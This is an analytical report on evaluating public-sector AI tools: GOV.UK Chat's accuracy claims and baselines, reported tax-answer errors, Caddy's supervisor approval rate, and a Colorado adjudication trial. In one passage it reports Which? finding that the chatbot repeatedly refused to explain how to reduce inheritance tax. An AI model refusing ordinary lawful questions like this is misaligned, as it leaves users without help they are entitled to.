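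The published guidance is the answer key, so an answer can pass even if it repeats a gap in the guidance. According to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot*, the chatbot does not use the manuals of HMRC, the British tax authority. If only a manual explains an exception to a tax rule, the exception could be missing from both the answer and the answer key.

If the 90% covers only questions the chatbot answered, it answers about 79% of in-scope questions accurately (0.88 × 0.90), answers 9% wrongly or incompletely, and doesn't answer the other 12%.

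### Which baseline GOV.UK Chat was compared with

The Government Digital Service said the chatbot's accuracy was in line with industry benchmarks and that it answered government questions more accurately than widely used consumer AI assistants. The service published no scores for either comparison. The Open Data Institute tested consumer models on government questions and found them generally accurate, but some answers were significantly wrong. The models were less accurate when the researchers made them answer more briefly.

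Consumer assistants are a sensible baseline, because many people would otherwise ask one. But the government also promotes GOV.UK Chat to people who would otherwise phone a helpline. Its launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support with new AI tool*, mentions call centres that take around 100,000 calls a day and research suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions.

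In the chatbot's official transparency record, published in October 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote that "there is no comparable legacy process" and listed only GOV.UK's search and navigation as alternatives. Pilot users found the chatbot faster and easier than browsing the site and about as good as searching it, but they were comparing convenience, not accuracy.

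Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told *The Times* that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context", according to Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*. The launch announcement, the transparency record and the Government Digital Service's posts about the chatbot give no accuracy figure for any departmental phone line. Helpline staff in other countries have scored from 17% (Canada, individual taxes) to 85% (the United States, tax law), so whether Murray's claim is true could depend on which phone line the chatbot is compared with.

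The government could test the claim by having callers ask the departments' phone staff a sample of the 26,000 questions from the pilots. The same graders could then score both the staff's answers and the chatbot's.

### Omitted thresholds and other reported errors

The Government Digital Service released the chatbot to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, and it had performed as well as it did in the pilot, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

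Criticism began in *The Times*, where the tax expert Dan Neidle called some of the chatbot's tax answers misleading. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) describes the reported examples as incorrect guidance on tax-free childcare and capital gains tax. According to Public Sector Network, someone asked what would happen to their eligibility for tax-free childcare if their income rose by £1,000 from £99,000. The chatbot reportedly replied that they would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit affecting them at that level.

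The scheme excludes people who expect an adjusted net income of more than £100,000. A person with exactly £100,000 is still eligible, so the conclusion was right if they had no other income. But the answer left out the threshold, and a little more taxable income would take the person over it. DSIT disputed Neidle's criticism and told National Technology News that the chatbot had responded appropriately (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*). A grader who checked only the conclusion might agree. But US auditors of the Medicare helpline counted an omission as inaccurate if it would mislead the caller, and the answer would fail under that rule.

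In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked the GOV.UK chatbot common tax questions. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (LITRG, 2026) describes a good answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return, and a plainly wrong one about giving a house to a sister. The chatbot said no capital gains tax would arise, although the tax rules generally treat such a gift as a disposal at market value.

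In a third answer, the chatbot began by saying confidently that someone with a £33,000 pension did not have to repay their winter fuel payment. That is right only if other income doesn't take their total taxable income above £35,000. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold, but a user might stop after the first line. A helpline adviser could have asked about other income before answering, though nobody has measured how often advisers do.

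Which?, the consumer organisation, mostly found non-answers and omissions. The chatbot repeatedly refused to explain how to reduce inheritance tax. Its answer about tax on rent was correct but left out new digital reporting rules for landlords. It explained those rules in detail when the tester then asked about them directly.

LITRG thought the chatbot's accuracy on tax was below 90%, but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than the government's. These tests identify kinds of error but can't replace the official figure, because the testers chose the questions and tried only a few. The government could publish accuracy by topic, since tax is among the subjects users ask about most.

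Staff do not check answers before users see them. Under "human review", the transparency record states that users can check the linked pages, and the *GOV.UK Chat terms and conditions* (2025) make them responsible for doing so. According to Which?, someone who acts on a wrong answer still owes the tax and may face a penalty. Air Canada's customers had more protection, because the tribunal did not expect them to double-check the chatbot.

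### Caddy and its 80% approval rate

Caddy is an AI tool that gives answers to advisers rather than directly to the public. A government AI team developed it with Citizens Advice Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford, a branch of the national advice charity. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* explains the procedure. An adviser who is unsure about a client's case asks Caddy, which searches GOV.UK and the charity's own guidance and drafts a reply. A supervisor approves or rejects the draft and can add comments. The adviser receives the answer only after this review, and then explains it to the client.

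DSIT's *Caddy* reports initial results from a randomised trial. Supervisors could pass on 80% of the drafts without revision, and a checked reply took about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve a client's issue. DSIT's summary doesn't give the number of advisers or cases, whether the trial randomised advisers, offices or questions, or the rates behind the two ratios. A 1.5-fold improvement could mean a rise from 20% of issues resolved to 30%, or from 60% to 90%.

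The Stanford account describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six offices, apparently the same project. It interprets the 80% as accuracy and concludes that Caddy was right eight times out of ten. But an approval rate also depends on how well supervisors judge the drafts. If the AI's accuracy is *a*, and supervisors approve a share *r* of its right drafts and a share *s* of its wrong ones, the approval rate is

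*ar* + (1 − *a*)*s*

Very different combinations produce the same 80%.

| AI's accuracy | Right drafts approved | Wrong drafts approved | Approval rate | Errors among approved drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| 80% | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 90% | 88% | 8% | 80% | 1% |

The case in the last row is quite possible, because a supervisor may revise an accurate draft to add context or make it clearer. The case in the first row is also possible if supervisors are busy and the errors are plausible. For example, the Indian eye surgeons who edited AI drafts let through some advice they disagreed with.

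The charity could find the real accuracy by having a benefits specialist regrade a random sample of drafts without seeing the supervisors' verdicts. The sample would need to include rejected drafts as well as approved ones, to show how often supervisors withhold a correct answer.

The time saving also depends on the baseline. According to the Stanford account, response times fell by 50%, from ten minutes to four, but that is a fall of 60%. If the ten minutes came from an earlier period, some of the saving may have come from supervisors paying closer attention to the queue during the pilot. A comparison with advisers who worked without Caddy during the same weeks would avoid this problem.

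Even at four minutes, some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves instead of waiting for a supervisor. The charity was considering this for experienced advisers. It also hoped to build a bank of fully vetted answers that advisers could use without another review, and perhaps offer clients a chatbot for basic questions.

Letting advisers approve Caddy's answers themselves would be a much weaker check, because they consult Caddy when they are unsure of the answer. The Los Angeles caseworkers, who also had only their memory to rely on, seldom corrected a wrong suggestion. A bank of vetted answers seems safer because the charity could check each one thoroughly once, though someone would still have to confirm that the answer fitted the client's circumstances and that the rules had not changed.

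### The Colorado trial

The most informative of these trials tested AI-drafted questions rather than factual answers. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes work on unemployment insurance with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, an official called an adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. The researchers built an AI that suggests topics and drafts these questions. They used a fairly small open model, trained on the work of experienced adjudicators, that could run inside the state's secure system.

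Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims, alternating weeks with and without the AI. The researchers randomised who started with the AI. They assigned each claim to four adjudicators, two with the AI and two without, and collected 788 draft questionnaires. Six reviewers from the state's quality assurance team and senior management then made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of questionnaires for the same claim, choosing the one they would rather send to a real recipient without knowing who or what had written either.

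All eight adjudicators found the AI useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Only half thought it saved time, and the measured drafting time fell by an average of just four seconds, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.8). Questionnaires became slightly longer, averaging 4.3 questions instead of 3.8.

| Comparison | Number of comparisons | Reviewers' preference |
|---|---|---|
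| AI alone or the questionnaire originally sent | 90 | AI 54%, original 31% |
| Unaided adjudicators in the trial or the questionnaire originally sent | 105 | Trial 56%, original 26% |
| Adjudicators with the AI or without it | 750 | No significant difference |
| Adjudicators with the AI or the AI alone | 202 | Adjudicators with the AI |

Magesh and colleagues write that the AI significantly outperformed the historical questionnaires. This claim is too strong for a *p*-value of 0.1, because if the reviewers had no real preference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. It is much clearer that the unaided adjudicators outperformed the same questionnaires (*p* = 0.001).

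The adjudicators used the AI's drafts unchanged only 22% of the time, but almost never discarded one entirely. Reviewers clearly preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones, but the edited drafts were no better than what the adjudicators wrote on their own. A study that compared only the edited and unedited drafts would have shown that human review improved them, but not that the AI had added no measurable benefit.

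The AI may have helped some people more than others. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and the reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with the AI to those they wrote without it. Their unaided drafts were weaker than their colleagues', and the gap disappeared when they used the AI. The researchers suggest it could help less experienced staff. That is reasonable, but they grouped the adjudicators by their answers to a survey taken after they had used the tool, not by experience. The finding also covers only two people, so it needs to be replicated.

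### Historical and concurrent baselines

A historical baseline comes from past records, and a concurrent one comes from people working without AI at the same time and under the same conditions as those using it. Suppose past questionnaires score 60 on some quality scale, and adjudicators in a trial score 75 whether or not they use AI. The AI appears to add 15 points over the historical baseline, but it adds none over the concurrent one, so the 15 points must come from something else about the trial.

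Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap in Colorado. The department did not select the eight adjudicators at random, so they may have been more expert than average. They also had no backlog to clear, and the trial's software displayed the details of each claim together. Finally, people may take more care when they know researchers are watching (the Hawthorne effect).

The trial can't separate these explanations. The researchers excluded claims that any of the eight had originally handled, so nobody reworked a familiar case. It would have helped to compare the eight's trial drafts with questionnaires they had written earlier for similar claims. Earlier work of the same quality would suggest that they had greater expertise, while worse earlier work would suggest that the trial conditions or the extra attention made the difference.

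The concurrent baseline is the right one for judging whether the AI improved the adjudicators' work during the trial. It is less clearly right for deciding whether to deploy the AI, since ordinary adjudicators have backlogs. Magesh and colleagues argue that the AI performed about as well as an experienced adjudicator under ideal conditions, so it could help when claims surge and an agency hires many inexperienced staff. This is plausible, but the trial did not test adjudicators under pressure, who might edit the drafts less carefully.

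The agency should also consider what it could achieve without AI. Both groups used new software that gathered the claim's details in one place. If that software produced much of the improvement over past questionnaires, the agency could adopt it without the drafting model. A trial with a third group using the old software would show how much the new software helped.

### What field records show about human review

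Records from normal use can show how often reviewers change a draft, how long they take and where a queue builds up. They can also show that one supervisor approves nearly everything while another rejects a third of similar drafts. The reasons aren't always clear from the records, so it helps to ask the staff as well. In the Colorado trial, which used past claims instead of live ones, the logs showed that the AI saved almost no time. The adjudicators' feedback suggested this was because editing the drafts for complex claims took up the time saved by producing them faster. Feedback from advisers in the Caddy pilot likewise drew attention to the waits for a supervisor.

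An unchanged draft is harder to interpret than an edited one, because the reviewer may have checked it properly or hardly read it. But an edit doesn't prove that the draft was wrong. Colorado's logs recorded the edits, but the researchers needed blind comparisons to show that the edits improved the drafts. In a service like GOV.UK Chat, where the user is the only reviewer, the app could record whether the user opened a source link, but not whether they noticed an exception on the page.

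Field records also can't show what staff would have done without the AI, unless the organisation keeps a comparison group. It could randomly select a small share of questions and have supervisors answer them before seeing the AI's draft. Specialists who don't know the source of each answer could then grade the supervisor's answer, the AI's draft and, for other questions of the same kind, the reviewed version. This would use up some of the time the AI was supposed to save, but only on the selected questions.

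Later outcomes may be more useful to measure than edits. Magesh and colleagues recommend tracking the number of rounds of questions, the time to a decision and the rate of appeals. Each measure misses some errors. An appeal, for example, reveals an error only if the claimant suspects one and has the energy to contest it.
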